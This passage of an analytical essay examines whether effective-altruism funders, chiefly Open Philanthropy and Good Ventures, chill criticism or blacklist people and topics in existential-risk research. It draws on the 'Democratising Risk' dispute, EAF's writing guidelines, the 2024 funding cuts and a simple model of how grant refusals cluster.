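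Refusing money from companies is a good way for an organisation that judges them, such as METR, to protect its integrity. An individual academic gains less by refusing, because other people decide what gets published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of social media papers had some link to industry through their authors, editors or anonymous referees. A researcher who took no industry money would often still have had their work judged by someone who did.

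### Outsiders discount funded work

Whether readers should trust funded research less is a separate question from whether they do. This argument justifies refusal only if readers know who funded the work and trust it less as a result, and if that loss of trust outweighs what the money made possible.

Oostrom cites research suggesting that doctors discount company-funded trials somewhat, but it isn't clear that this changes what they prescribe. Oostrom roughly calculates that properly discounting sponsored results would be associated with 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs and 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions. Readers can also use funding as an excuse to dismiss work they dislike. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google rejected criticism from a group called Campaign for Accountability on the grounds that Google's rival Oracle was paying for it.

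Outsiders distrust parts of AI safety research, but money may not be the main reason. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' past suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The publication Transformer links the distrust mainly to the field's tight social circles and its habit of bypassing peer review. A researcher who refused the grants but kept publishing on LessWrong would still face most of this distrust.

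The standard reply is that researchers should disclose their funding and let readers judge the work on its merits. This is reasonable as long as people disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42% of the social media papers that declared no competing interests had ties that the journals' rules covered. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts in which people proposed omitting or playing down a project's connection to effective altruism. That is an anecdote, and nobody seems to have measured how often grantees leave out their funders. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is inadequate in any case, and would rather keep academics and interested companies apart.

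A researcher can solve the problem of discounting alone, unlike that of selection, but only if the refusal is public. Otherwise, readers will probably assume that anyone who works on existential risk takes EA money. Hardly anyone can have gained credibility by refusing, because public refusals are so rare.

### The money's source is tainted

Kemp told Jones and Klemperer that he had not yet met an effective altruist who was sceptical about making money from cryptocurrency, although he himself thought its social value was very questionable and scams were common. He wondered why people in the movement were appalled by Bankman-Fried's fraud but relaxed about his other practices, such as lobbying Congress on crypto regulation.

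Money from fraud should be treated differently from money made in an objectionable but lawful business. Stolen money belongs to someone else, so the recipient has no right to keep it, however good the research. But recipients can act on this only if they know, or should have suspected, where the money came from. The professors who thought they had "just a grant" could hardly have refused it because of a fraud that had not yet been discovered, though they could have asked more about the donor.

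Most EA money for existential risk research comes from lawful fortunes, above all Moskovitz's, which began with Facebook. Objecting to that money requires believing both that Facebook did serious harm and that accepting a grant makes things worse. The second belief is harder to defend, because a grant leaves the donor with less money. The best argument for it is that the donor's reputation benefits from association with respected recipients. Tobacco companies used their grants this way. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that jurors in a 1990 Mississippi trial saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the industry's research council had supported.

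Defenders of taking the money reply that it will do more good funding research than staying with the donor, and that refusing it undoes none of the original harm. This reply is strong when the fortune was made lawfully, particularly if the work wouldn't happen otherwise. Critics also need to say where they draw the line, because universities and older foundations depend on fortunes that would not all pass the same scrutiny.

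Someone who refuses money mainly to avoid complicity, or to stop the donor from using the recipient's name, fully achieves that aim whatever anyone else does. But refusing does nothing for the people who were harmed. FTX's customers, for example, could benefit only if recipients gave the money back.

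## What did the dispute over "Democratising Risk" show?

The best evidence that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing EA money comes from the making of *Democratising Risk*, which Cremer and Kemp released in December 2021. They said senior scholars had warned them that people could lose funding over criticism like theirs, and that some of these scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication. Nobody has produced evidence that a funder punished Cremer or Kemp or threatened to, but the fear of losing funding apparently changed how people behaved.

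### What Cremer and Kemp argued

Cremer and Kemp called what they saw as the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in people becoming, or giving way to, "posthuman" beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, no matter who has it or when they live. Strong longtermists think that in at least some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. Someone who accepts all three will share Bostrom's view that failing to reach technological maturity would be an existential catastrophe. They will also think preventing this failure is an overwhelming duty, which may justify exceptional measures.

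Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that few writers accept every part of this approach. They meant it as an ideal type, a simplified model that real texts resemble to different degrees. To show its influence, they compared citation counts. In May 2021 Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations, while a 2018 paper with a different framework had 24. They called the comparison imperfect, and it is rather weak evidence, because Bostrom's 2002 paper had sixteen more years to collect citations and people also cite papers they disagree with, as Cremer and Kemp did themselves.

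They objected that very few people hold all three beliefs, so a field that relies on the combination may misjudge which risks matter. They were not trying to refute the beliefs, and in a post announcing the paper on the movement's forum, they said they agreed with some parts of each. They called the field "elitist", meaning that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce the people who make its decisions. Some readers took the word as an insult.

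Cremer and Kemp also worried that fear of extinction could help justify dangerous policies. Kinstler (2022), in *The good delusion*, an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, gives an example of the kind of policy critics have in mind. Bostrom told an audience in 2019 that stopping individuals from causing a catastrophe might require "ubiquitous surveillance". Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes could happen from the ethical question of which future humanity should want. They also wanted the field to borrow methods from established risk research and let far more people help decide what to do.

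Several things could have annoyed the funders. Cremer and Kemp wrote that the techno-utopian worldview seemed to resonate with funders, and named Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as an example. They listed the billionaires behind the main institutes in a footnote. In the forum post, they went further and called on the movement to break up its big funding bodies. They wrote that having a few wealthy donors and their advisers steer a whole field is "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst".

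But funders also had reasons not to mind. Cremer and Kemp wanted more and better research on extinction, and Open Philanthropy's own 2014 case for such work did not depend entirely on longtermism. The movement had also rewarded Cremer for criticism before. Her website lists a July 2020 forum prize for an essay objecting to the movement's emphasis on "value alignment", meaning agreement with its outlook. Kinstler reports that the essay became one of the forum's most-read posts that year.

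### Twenty-eight versions

"Democratising Risk" was published in its twenty-eighth version. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, about half of them sought out by Cremer and Kemp as likely sceptics. The pair wrote that many of the effective altruists among the reviewers argued about the substance, disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. Others accused them of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in the process. They also said the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, though this was their impression of a small group and they did not measure it.

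Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or did not dominate the field, and that effective altruism already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer and Kemp, these same people then tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Many were senior scholars, who said privately that any criticism of the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp added that they did not know whether this fear was justified.

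Colleagues warned the authors that, in the words of Kinstler's article, "they and their institutions might lose funding". Some of these colleagues may have thought they were protecting the authors, but a reader of the article could easily mistake the warnings for a threat from a funder.

"Tried to prevent" could mean anything from advising a junior colleague to wait to telling them that their job depends on it. In a January 2023 Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer wrote that some effective altruists "urged us not to publish" because they thought the authors' institutes might vanish. That sounds more like pressure than an order. The authors did not name the scholars, to protect their privacy, and none of the scholars seems to have given their own version in public.

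Reviewers may have had other reasons to want the paper delayed. One of the most popular replies on the forum called it poorly argued, saying that it covered too much and barely considered the case for differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer replied that she and Kemp had meant to point out open questions, and that nobody expected other work in the field to answer every possible objection. The complaint seems fair, since she and Kemp had consulted many sceptics who could have supplied the missing arguments. But it doesn't explain why someone who wanted a better paper would bring up donors.

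It is also possible that some reviewers mentioned funding because it was easier than telling a colleague that the work wasn't good enough. The authors' account of the conversations would then be accurate, but we would still be wrong to infer that all these scholars were afraid of Open Philanthropy.

The same commenter thought researchers who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding, but said this paper came nowhere near justifying that. Others replied that funders can't easily separate an argument's quality from their own agreement with it. The exchange gives critics who read it a reason to worry about their next grant.

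### What MacAskill and a future Open Philanthropy employee replied

MacAskill replied on the forum while on holiday, after skimming the paper. He was sorry that the authors had had to worry about funding. He said he would be excited to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or of the practical conclusions people draw from them, and asked anyone who wanted money for such work to write to him. His reply is good evidence against the crudest fear, that the movement's leaders cut off anyone who criticises them. It is less reassuring to a researcher who worries about subtler consequences, and people in the movement would still decide which criticism to fund.

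A commenter who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years and was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy wrote a much longer defence. The commenter disclosed both jobs and said the views were personal. They had attended two private meetings of the movement's leaders and heard many conversations among senior figures and large funders, and could not imagine these people cutting off an organisation over a serious critique. They had spent a lot of time looking for proof of retaliation and found only vague accusations.

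The commenter gave the example of an article about censorship in the movement. Its only specific case was a Facebook post that a moderator deleted in 2013. The moderator now considered the deletion a mistake, and the employee who phoned the post's author was a personal friend who wanted to discuss the post's ideas. Kinstler later told what looks like the same story, without those details, as an example of the movement's leaders managing its image.

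The commenter's testimony deserves some weight, because few people outside the funders had heard so many of their private conversations. But the commenter had just accepted a job with the accused party. Attending leaders' meetings also wouldn't reveal much about ordinary grant decisions, in which a programme officer can lose interest in an applicant without explaining why to anyone.

The commenter also argued from grant records. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, so the commenter found it "inconceivable" that one paper would end its funding. Kemp's institute, CSER, did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so the commenter reasoned that it had no Open Philanthropy funding to lose.

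The argument about CSER is weak. An institute without a grant may still hope for one, and it can lose that chance without anyone cutting existing funding. CSER's absence from the database in 2021 also doesn't show why it had no grant. It may not have applied, it may have had enough money, or Open Philanthropy may have thought little of its work. The commenter said they had no idea whether ideological differences were the reason.

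CSER did have some EA money from other sources. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an entry on the movement's forum, reports that it had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, and EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $6,917 for a research assistant there. But it had substantial support from outside the movement. Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) records £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries, and Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a large research project that the foundation supported at the centre. Kemp's employer therefore probably had less to fear from Open Philanthropy than Cremer's did.

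Cremer was more exposed. She was a research scholar at her institute, and the grants Open Philanthropy lists for the institute include $1,586,224 and $3,121,861 for its research scholars programme. CERN's short biography, *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, says that she would begin a doctorate in autumn 2021 on one of the institute's scholarships. Open Philanthropy had recommended $939,263 for new doctoral positions there in February 2020, according to its page *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. The page does not name the students, but Open Philanthropy quite likely paid for much of Cremer's time at the institute, possibly including some of her work on the paper.

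Cremer called the long comment "great" and largely agreed with it. She, too, had seen no evidence that justified the senior scholars' reaction. She and Kemp had asked them why they expected Open Philanthropy to punish criticism, and found the answers unconvincing. Her own experience with the funder's staff suggested the opposite. But she was concerned that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had expected punishment and acted on that expectation. She wrote that Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well while researchers lower in the hierarchy did harm by assuming that it wouldn't.

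### How people can fear a funder that has done nothing

Cremer's answer suggests how self-censorship can spread from people who fear a funder to the junior researchers who depend on them.

A senior scholar's institute might depend on a grant of $3,121,861, the size of the larger one for research scholars. If the scholar sees a 1% chance that a critical paper would stop the grant from being renewed, the expected loss is about $31,000. The scholar gains little from a junior colleague's paper, so discouraging it looks prudent even though the scholar is 99% sure that nothing would happen. The junior researcher needs the scholar for references, introductions and perhaps the next contract, so they may drop the paper because of what the scholar thinks, without forming their own view of the funder.

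The belief can then last for years because nobody tests it. If the paper never appears, the funder never gets the chance to tolerate it. Newcomers notice that experienced people keep quiet and reasonably assume they have a good reason. In her Vox essay, Cremer described young effective altruists who deferred to senior ones out of modesty or a fear of sounding stupid. Such deference would make a belief like this spread faster.

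Having several funders would reduce the problem if they judged applicants independently. If a scholar's institute got a tenth of its income from each of ten such funders, the scholar could offend one and the institute would lose at most a tenth of its income. If the funders all consulted the same few advisers, the scholar would be little safer than with a single funder.

There are signs that this kind of fear was real. One participant in the forum discussion used a pseudonym because, they explained, open disagreement would probably destroy any chance of a job or grant in the movement. Cremer received about a dozen private messages from effective altruists who thanked her for speaking up or admitted they had not dared to. Many of the people Kinstler interviewed wanted to remain anonymous because they feared losing funding or professional opportunities. A spokesman for the Centre for Effective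 Altruism denied that the community would retaliate.

These people may have been wrong about the penalty, but they did withhold their names or their criticism. It is not known how many others did the same. A dozen messages is few compared with the more than 2,500 effective altruists who answered a survey in 2019, according to Kinstler. But most people who are afraid to speak probably don't write to a stranger about it.

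### What happened to the authors

Neither author seems to have lost a position because of the paper. The Future of Humanity Institute was still funding Cremer's doctorate in November 2022, eleven months after the paper came out (Kinstler). Nothing suggests that the paper led to the institute's closure in 2024. Cremer's later work is mostly in cognitive science and AI safety. She has started a journal club on the two subjects, been involved in an AI alignment group in Zurich, and helped run a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2023. Her list of publications still includes *Democratising Risk* as a preprint.

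The Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists Kemp as a research associate. He continued to criticise the movement, notably in his interview with Jones and Klemperer, and later co-wrote the Open Philanthropy-supported review of the field.

The penalty that the senior scholars predicted does not seem to have followed. This is some evidence that the scholars were wrong, but publicity may have protected the authors. They had accused people close to the funders of suppressing criticism, so a funding cut soon afterwards would have looked like proof. A little-known researcher who published the same arguments without a forum post would not have had that protection. Funders can also reject a new application much more easily than they can stop a scholarship halfway, and neither author seems to have said whether they later applied to Open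 Philanthropy for a grant of their own.

Cremer had less to lose in the movement than most critics. She had stopped calling herself an effective altruist by mid-2020, and described the paper to Kinstler as her "parting gift". In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office proposing reforms to make funding decisions more open and less concentrated. She came away thinking he considered the existing process good enough. MacAskill disputes this, and told Kinstler he favoured "increasing donor diversity". The movement ran a contest for essays criticising it, but Cremer was unimpressed. She wrote in Vox that effective altruists had left 253 comments on the paper and changed nothing that mattered.

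In her Vox essay, written after FTX's collapse, she blamed weak institutions more than longtermism or utilitarianism. Vox disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded a grant to its Future Perfect section in 2022. Vox's decision to publish the essay is weak evidence against the self-censorship argument, because Bankman-Fried was already bankrupt and facing criminal charges, so Vox had no future grants from him to protect.

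The essay also revealed a draft scoring system from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had been leaked to Cremer in 2019. Staff were to use it to rate attendees at the movement's conferences for qualities including IQ, conscientiousness and being "value-aligned". People who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for the movement's organisations scored highest. The person behind the scheme told Cremer that they had abandoned it.

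When Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared the essay on the forum, one reader replied that most charities keep databases of potential supporters and rank them by how useful they might be. Another doubted that such databases usually include guesses at people's IQ. The scheme was for finding recruits and donors, not choosing grantees, so it doesn't show that critics lost funding. But a researcher who heard about it would have had reason to suspect that agreement with the movement counted in their favour.

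The most serious claim in the essay comes from a private message to Cremer. Its sender had tried to point out problems with the system, and wrote that "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". If this is true, it is the kind of retaliation that the long comment's author had looked for but not found. But Cremer did not publish the sender's name, the funder or the date, so nobody else can check it.

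## Do the main funders blacklist people or ideas?

Nobody has produced a list of people whom the main funders refuse to support. But in 2024 the field's largest donor stopped funding several topics and much of one community's work, regardless of the merits of individual proposals, which is a blacklist in one ordinary sense of the word. Even without a list or rule, researchers can be rejected repeatedly because funders who share advisers and information tend to turn down the same people.

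### Has anyone seen a list of names?

The only public list of people and organisations that supposedly could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money is the commenter's list mentioned earlier, which is an outsider's guess.

The best-known general accusation comes from "Doing EA Better", a post that about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published anonymously in January 2023. They argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" critiques, such as technical corrections in its own vocabulary, but resists "deep" ones, which attack its basic methods or prominent figures. They said that writing a deep critique drastically lowers a person's odds of getting a grant. They also thought that if someone admitted to heretical views in an application, word would spread and other funders in the movement might never support that person either.

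The post names nobody who lost a grant this way. Its authors reasoned from what they had seen, including which projects got money, how similar the grantmakers were, and how some grantmakers dismissed scientific work because the scientists were not "value-aligned" enough. Their main example was an essay that warned about conflicts of interest and money from crypto billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The essay won nothing in the movement's criticism contest, and its author had used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. The example shows that the author was afraid, and perhaps that the judges missed a good essay, but no funder had turned the author down.

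In the comments John Halstead, who had until recently been a researcher in the movement, asked which major critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious personal consequences. He had co-written a critique which claimed that most of the money effective altruists had spent was highly suboptimal, and people had rewarded him for it. The authors replied that there were few examples because frightened people don't publish, and they offered their own post as an example. Halstead called this self-fulfilling, since anyone can write under a pseudonym and then cite the pseudonym as proof of danger.

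Halstead was right to ask for cases, but the lack of them is weak evidence, because we would expect few named victims whether fear kept critics quiet or funders never retaliated. The distinction between shallow and deep critiques is also hard to test. When Halstead put forward his own critique as a deep one, the authors replied that his orthodox views and name recognition made his criticism more acceptable. They may be right, but if every critique the movement rewards is classed as acceptable, no example could count against the claim.

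The authors also had a financial stake, since most of them either held precarious, grant-dependent jobs or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They had good reason to stay anonymous, because they wanted the movement's money and feared losing it, but their anonymity makes it impossible to check whether any of them had been refused a grant.

David Thorstad is a better counterexample than Halstead. In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) invited readers of the effective altruism forum to read a blog of doubts about the movement, and gave an Oxford philosophy address for replies. He worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which effective altruist donors helped to fund. His criticism is fundamental. The podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, in which he appears, refers to three of his papers, which challenge the value that longtermists put on reducing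 existential risk and the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself.

One of them, "High risk, low reward", argues that the common assumption of a high extinction risk weakens the case for the field. Suppose humanity faces the same extinction risk, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value. The expected number of centuries still to come is then (1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing the risk for this century only would raise that number to 1/*r*, a gain of exactly one century whatever *r* is. On these assumptions, a high risk makes the expected future short, and a century of complete safety is worth only one more century of human life. A donor who accepted this would have to give up the astronomical estimates of value behind much longtermist giving, unless they also believed that the risk will soon fall and stay low.

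Thorstad's case shows that a fundamental critic can hold a post that EA money supports, but not that critics have the same chances as everyone else. An institute hired him, so no funder had to approve a grant to him by name, and a university can't easily dismiss a researcher over a blog. He also made his arguments in the form that academic philosophers reward. A freelance critic who depends on a new grant every year is in a much weaker position.

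### The guidelines on pessimism about the future

Knutsson's 2019 allegations are more specific than anything in "Doing EA Better", and documents support part of them. They concern the idea that the future will probably contain more bad than good. Knutsson was a doctoral student at Stockholm University and had worked for the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which tried to reduce suffering in the long-term future.

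In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1,000,000. That month Stefan Torges, a manager at EAF, showed Knutsson two unpublished sets of guidelines on how to write about the far future. EAF had written one set. Nick Beckstead, one of the two Open Philanthropy staff members who had investigated the grant, had written the other. Beckstead's doctoral thesis argued that the future could be astronomically valuable, roughly the opposite of the pessimistic view. Knutsson says EAF's managers told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed their guidelines. He also gathered from a conversation with one of the managers that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines.

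*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) gives a different reason, which is that someone might try to bring about human extinction if they held three beliefs: that the future will be bad on balance, that one should act on one's own calculation of consequences even against common sense, and that one should take ideas literally. EAF already discouraged the second belief and regarded the third as central to effective altruism, so it asked writers to promote the first less. It recommended practical articles on preventing suffering, and it wanted anyone who did defend pessimism to include the best arguments against it. The request covered personal blogs and scholarly publications.

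The guidelines add, "We do not ask you to lie or distort your views," and tell writers to choose honesty if it conflicts with cooperation. But they also list "increased access to large donors" among the benefits that EAF expected. So EAF linked restraint about an idea to money in writing. This doesn't show that Open Philanthropy made its grant on that condition. EAF first wrote the guidelines in March 2019, four months before the grant. That timing is consistent with such a condition, but also with Open Philanthropy having come to trust EAF more.

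The arrangement was reciprocal, at least on paper. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead asked organisations that write about existential risk to pay more attention to the concerns of people who prioritise suffering. Open Philanthropy, MacAskill, Bostrom and several organisations endorsed his document. Vollmer and colleagues say he wrote it in response to theirs.

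In the discussion of *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, a reader doubted that this was a fair exchange, because Beckstead's side only had to mention dangers it already had reason to care about, while the other side had to weaken the case for its own values. EAF replied that both documents included a request for balance, that most of the feedback had been positive, and that it would review the guidelines within the year. It also published the guidelines. The reader's objection still seems sound, because a request for balance is harder on the side with fewer supporters and less money.

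Knutsson asked EAF by email whether writing or distributing the guidelines had made it more likely to get a grant, and he put similar questions to Open Philanthropy. Torges declined to answer, and Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its page about the grant. Neither reply shows that the guidelines made a grant more likely, though it would have been easy to say "no" if that was true. Knutsson suspects that the people behind the guidelines wanted to suppress a rival view, and he doubts that fear of violence was their only motive. He has no direct evidence of this, and he says he does not ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF.

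None of this amounts to a ban on Knutsson. By his own account, EAF raised the prospect of funding him, on terms he didn't like. He asked EAF's research arm to remove him from its website, and he turned down Torges's offer to help change the title or abstract of a forthcoming paper, "The World Destruction Argument". He could afford to do so because a university employed him. His case comes closer than most to a refusal on principle, although he describes a probable offer, not an actual grant.

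### What Good Ventures dropped in 2024

The evidence for a rule against topics and a community is much stronger, since the donor explained it himself. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive announced in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not expand into new causes in the near term. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, later estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. On that figure the cut came to less than $30 million a year, which was still a large loss for the fields affected.

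Neither body published a full list. Berger's post mentioned research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). A commenter added wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Rethink Priorities, a research group that had depended on Good Ventures to fund much of its recent work on shrimp and insects, confirmed both animal areas. Total funding for farm animals stayed the same, so money moved from shrimp to chickens and pigs.

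The animal work has little to do with existential risk, but digital minds and the change that affected Habryka are more relevant. Habryka belongs to the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong and from which many of the people and ideas in AI safety have come. He said that Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer fund Lightcone, although Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained one of Good Ventures' priorities.

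Habryka therefore rejected the official description of the change, calling it "more of a blacklist than a simple redirecting of resources". He accused Good Ventures of "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might arrive at while pursuing the same aims. He gave digital minds as an example. The people he knew in that area had started with a concern about how AI would develop and concluded that the moral status of AI systems mattered to how humans should control them. Under the new policy, researchers who reached that conclusion would lose their funding. Habryka wanted Good Ventures to judge his work only by its effect on AI risk.

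Moskovitz answered that he had first tried to "take a scalpel to the problem", but couldn't tell in advance which grants would cause trouble. He couldn't know all the grantees, didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough, and felt responsible for what his money supported. He concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to drop the areas causing problems. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if supporting it seemed to do good on average.

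Moskovitz objected mainly to that community's habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions. He thought this made room for people with fringe views, and he did not want to find out later that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it respected.

Readers mostly took this to be about public relations, which annoyed Moskovitz. He said that every extra area also used up limited energy, attention and political influence, and added stress. But reputation was clearly part of it, since he worried that research on digital minds would make people think of *Terminator* whenever they heard about AI safety. One commenter pointed out that nearly all the recent bad press had concerned work that Good Ventures would go on funding. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of bad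 press, but said he wanted less of it.

Moskovitz had also considered giving an independent body a lump sum to spend as it liked, so that nobody could blame him for its grants. His staff told him this was naive. People in San Francisco held him responsible for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin in later years, though Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin himself. A funder who expects this kind of blame will want to keep his money out of a disliked area even when it passes through several intermediaries.

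Habryka seems right that this was a blacklist, in the sense that it was a rule. The rule covered a community as well as some topics, and Moskovitz said openly that he would apply it even to work that might do more good than harm. Habryka thanked him for making this clearer than the announcement had.

There is less evidence for the charge that the rule forbade *conclusions*. Habryka based it on an email he had received and on what he had heard "through the grapevine". Nothing suggests that Good Ventures wanted researchers to find that AI systems can't suffer. Moskovitz wrote that he thought digital minds deserve moral concern, and hoped another donor would pay for the research.

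Moskovitz had no obligation to fund any of this, and most donors exclude far more than they support. The rule matters because he provides a large share of the field's money, and because it could deter people from applying.

An anonymous commenter claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff had heard "we are not doing XYZ anymore", when they should have heard that they needed to find another donor. Berger denied that Open Philanthropy was closed to these areas and said it would look for other donors. *An update from Good Ventures* apologised to the grantees who had lost their funding. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called the past year the start of a major change of direction, as Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted. Other donors gave $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, which suggests that Berger was sincere about looking for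 them, though the total doesn't show how much reached the abandoned areas.

Habryka told Moskovitz that the decision had made people more afraid to speak or to work on unusual questions. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's knowledge of the community, that there was "empirically a chilling effect". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

### Critics, conservatives and a later change of policy

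In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, tried to correct several beliefs about its grants. He said that it was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it, and that it regularly recommended right-of-center policy groups to donors. After a reader noted that he had not mentioned Good Ventures, Muehlhauser explained that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy" and said they might change, but denied that Good Ventures avoided everything slightly right of center. He also said that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, but that he lacked good proposals.

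Habryka thought this understated the change. He said Good Ventures had almost never refused a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, whereas the outside donors turned down most of the grants it sent them. If so, two equally good proposals would have had very different chances depending on their politics, even if a sympathetic adviser backed both. He added that founders would notice this and avoid working with the political right. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently found money for such work, and that Good Ventures itself funded many projects that dealt with Republicans.

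They also disagreed about how much Good Ventures still dominated. Habryka estimated that it supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, especially for his own team. Habryka then credited Open Philanthropy with half of the outside money in one large joint project, or about $10 million a year, and estimated that it would need about three such projects to bring the outside share above 5%. He may have been roughly right for 2024, but by 2025 outside donors supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's total. Habryka would presumably exclude any money those donors would have given anyway, which would lower the share.

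Neither man had much evidence about how critics were treated. Muehlhauser had only the list mentioned earlier of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies, and a funder can tolerate that but still dislike criticism of its own donor. Habryka's "honest best guess" was that publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures could well lose someone a grant, and that criticising Open Philanthropy was less dangerous. He didn't name anyone who had lost a grant this way. His own case is ambiguous, because he had severely criticised Moskovitz but also belonged to the community Moskovitz had decided to stop funding, and either could explain why Lightcone got nothing.

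Habryka identified a subtler problem. Open Philanthropy needs to stay on good terms with its main donor, Moskovitz, and staff who keep disagreeing with him are likely to drift towards his view or leave. Habryka therefore expected its estimates of what works to be least reliable where Moskovitz had strong feelings about reputation. Muehlhauser pointed out that his colleagues disagreed about grants all the time and never decided them by majority vote.

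In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding research on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, the study of how large-scale choices shape humanity's future. It would judge these other areas case by case for now. Berger did not think this was a huge change, given how much Open Philanthropy now worked with other donors, and did not mention the rationality community.

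In 2026, however, Moskovitz helped fund Lightcone Commons, the joint grant round described earlier. If Habryka's organisation runs it, as the name suggests, Moskovitz has considerably relaxed his decision to stay away from that community. A researcher who gave up on an area in 2024 may therefore be following a rule that no longer exists.

### How refusals cluster without a list

When three funders all reject a researcher's application, whether the refusals are suspicious depends on how independently the funders decide. The researcher may understandably suspect that they agreed among themselves, especially if the researcher has criticised one of them.

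Suppose three funders each reject 70% of applicants. If they decide independently, all three reject about 34% of applicants (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the other 66% get at least one grant. If two of the funders copy the first, all three reject the same 70%, and only 30% get funding, even though each funder makes as many grants as before.

Real funders probably fall somewhere in between. The two middle rows below use invented figures to show what happens then.

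| How the funders decide | Share of applicants all three reject |
|---|---|
| Independently, with a 70% chance of rejection for everyone | 34% |
| Independently, but each rejects 50% of the stronger half and 90% of the weaker half | 43% |
| Two funders each copy the first half the time and otherwise decide independently | 51% |
| Two funders always copy the first | 70% |

The 43% shows that refusals cluster even among funders who never speak to each other, because they all notice when a proposal is weak. This is harmless, or even a good sign. Copying does more damage to good applicants. On the same figures, a researcher in the stronger half has a one in eight chance of three refusals if the funders decide independently, but a one in two chance if two of them copy the first.

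Funders have understandable reasons to rely on each other's decisions. Many grants go to individuals or new groups with little published work, so a grantmaker will want to ask someone who knows the applicant. In a small field, several grantmakers are likely to ask the same person. One lukewarm reference can then lead to several rejections, and the applicant will probably never learn about the reference.

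The field's close personal ties make this more likely. "Doing EA Better" counted six Open Philanthropy staff, about a tenth of the total, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. It also noted that Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before joining Open Philanthropy, which later gave that institute more than $14 million. It did not accuse him of misconduct. But people with this history will know things about applicants that aren't in their applications.

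Knutsson's emails show how such information can spread. After Knutsson declined to endorse the guidelines, Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick", whom Knutsson took to be Beckstead, and Knutsson agreed. Even so, a grantmaker in another country may well have learned that a doctoral student who had not asked him for money did not want to endorse guidelines that the grantmaker had helped to shape.

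A funder may also treat another funder's refusal as evidence against an applicant. Economists call this worry adverse selection, meaning that a funder's applicants may be mostly people whom other funders, knowing something it doesn't, have already turned away. Suppose half of all applicants would do good work, and the first funder accepts 45% of these and 15% of the rest. It rejects 70% of applicants overall, and only about 39% of those it rejects would do good work. A second funder who knows of the rejection therefore has a reason to be more cautious, and a third who knows of two rejections has a stronger one. Their caution is sensible, but if the first funder misjudged the applicant, or rejected them only because of a rule like Good Ventures', the later funders unknowingly repeat the mistake.

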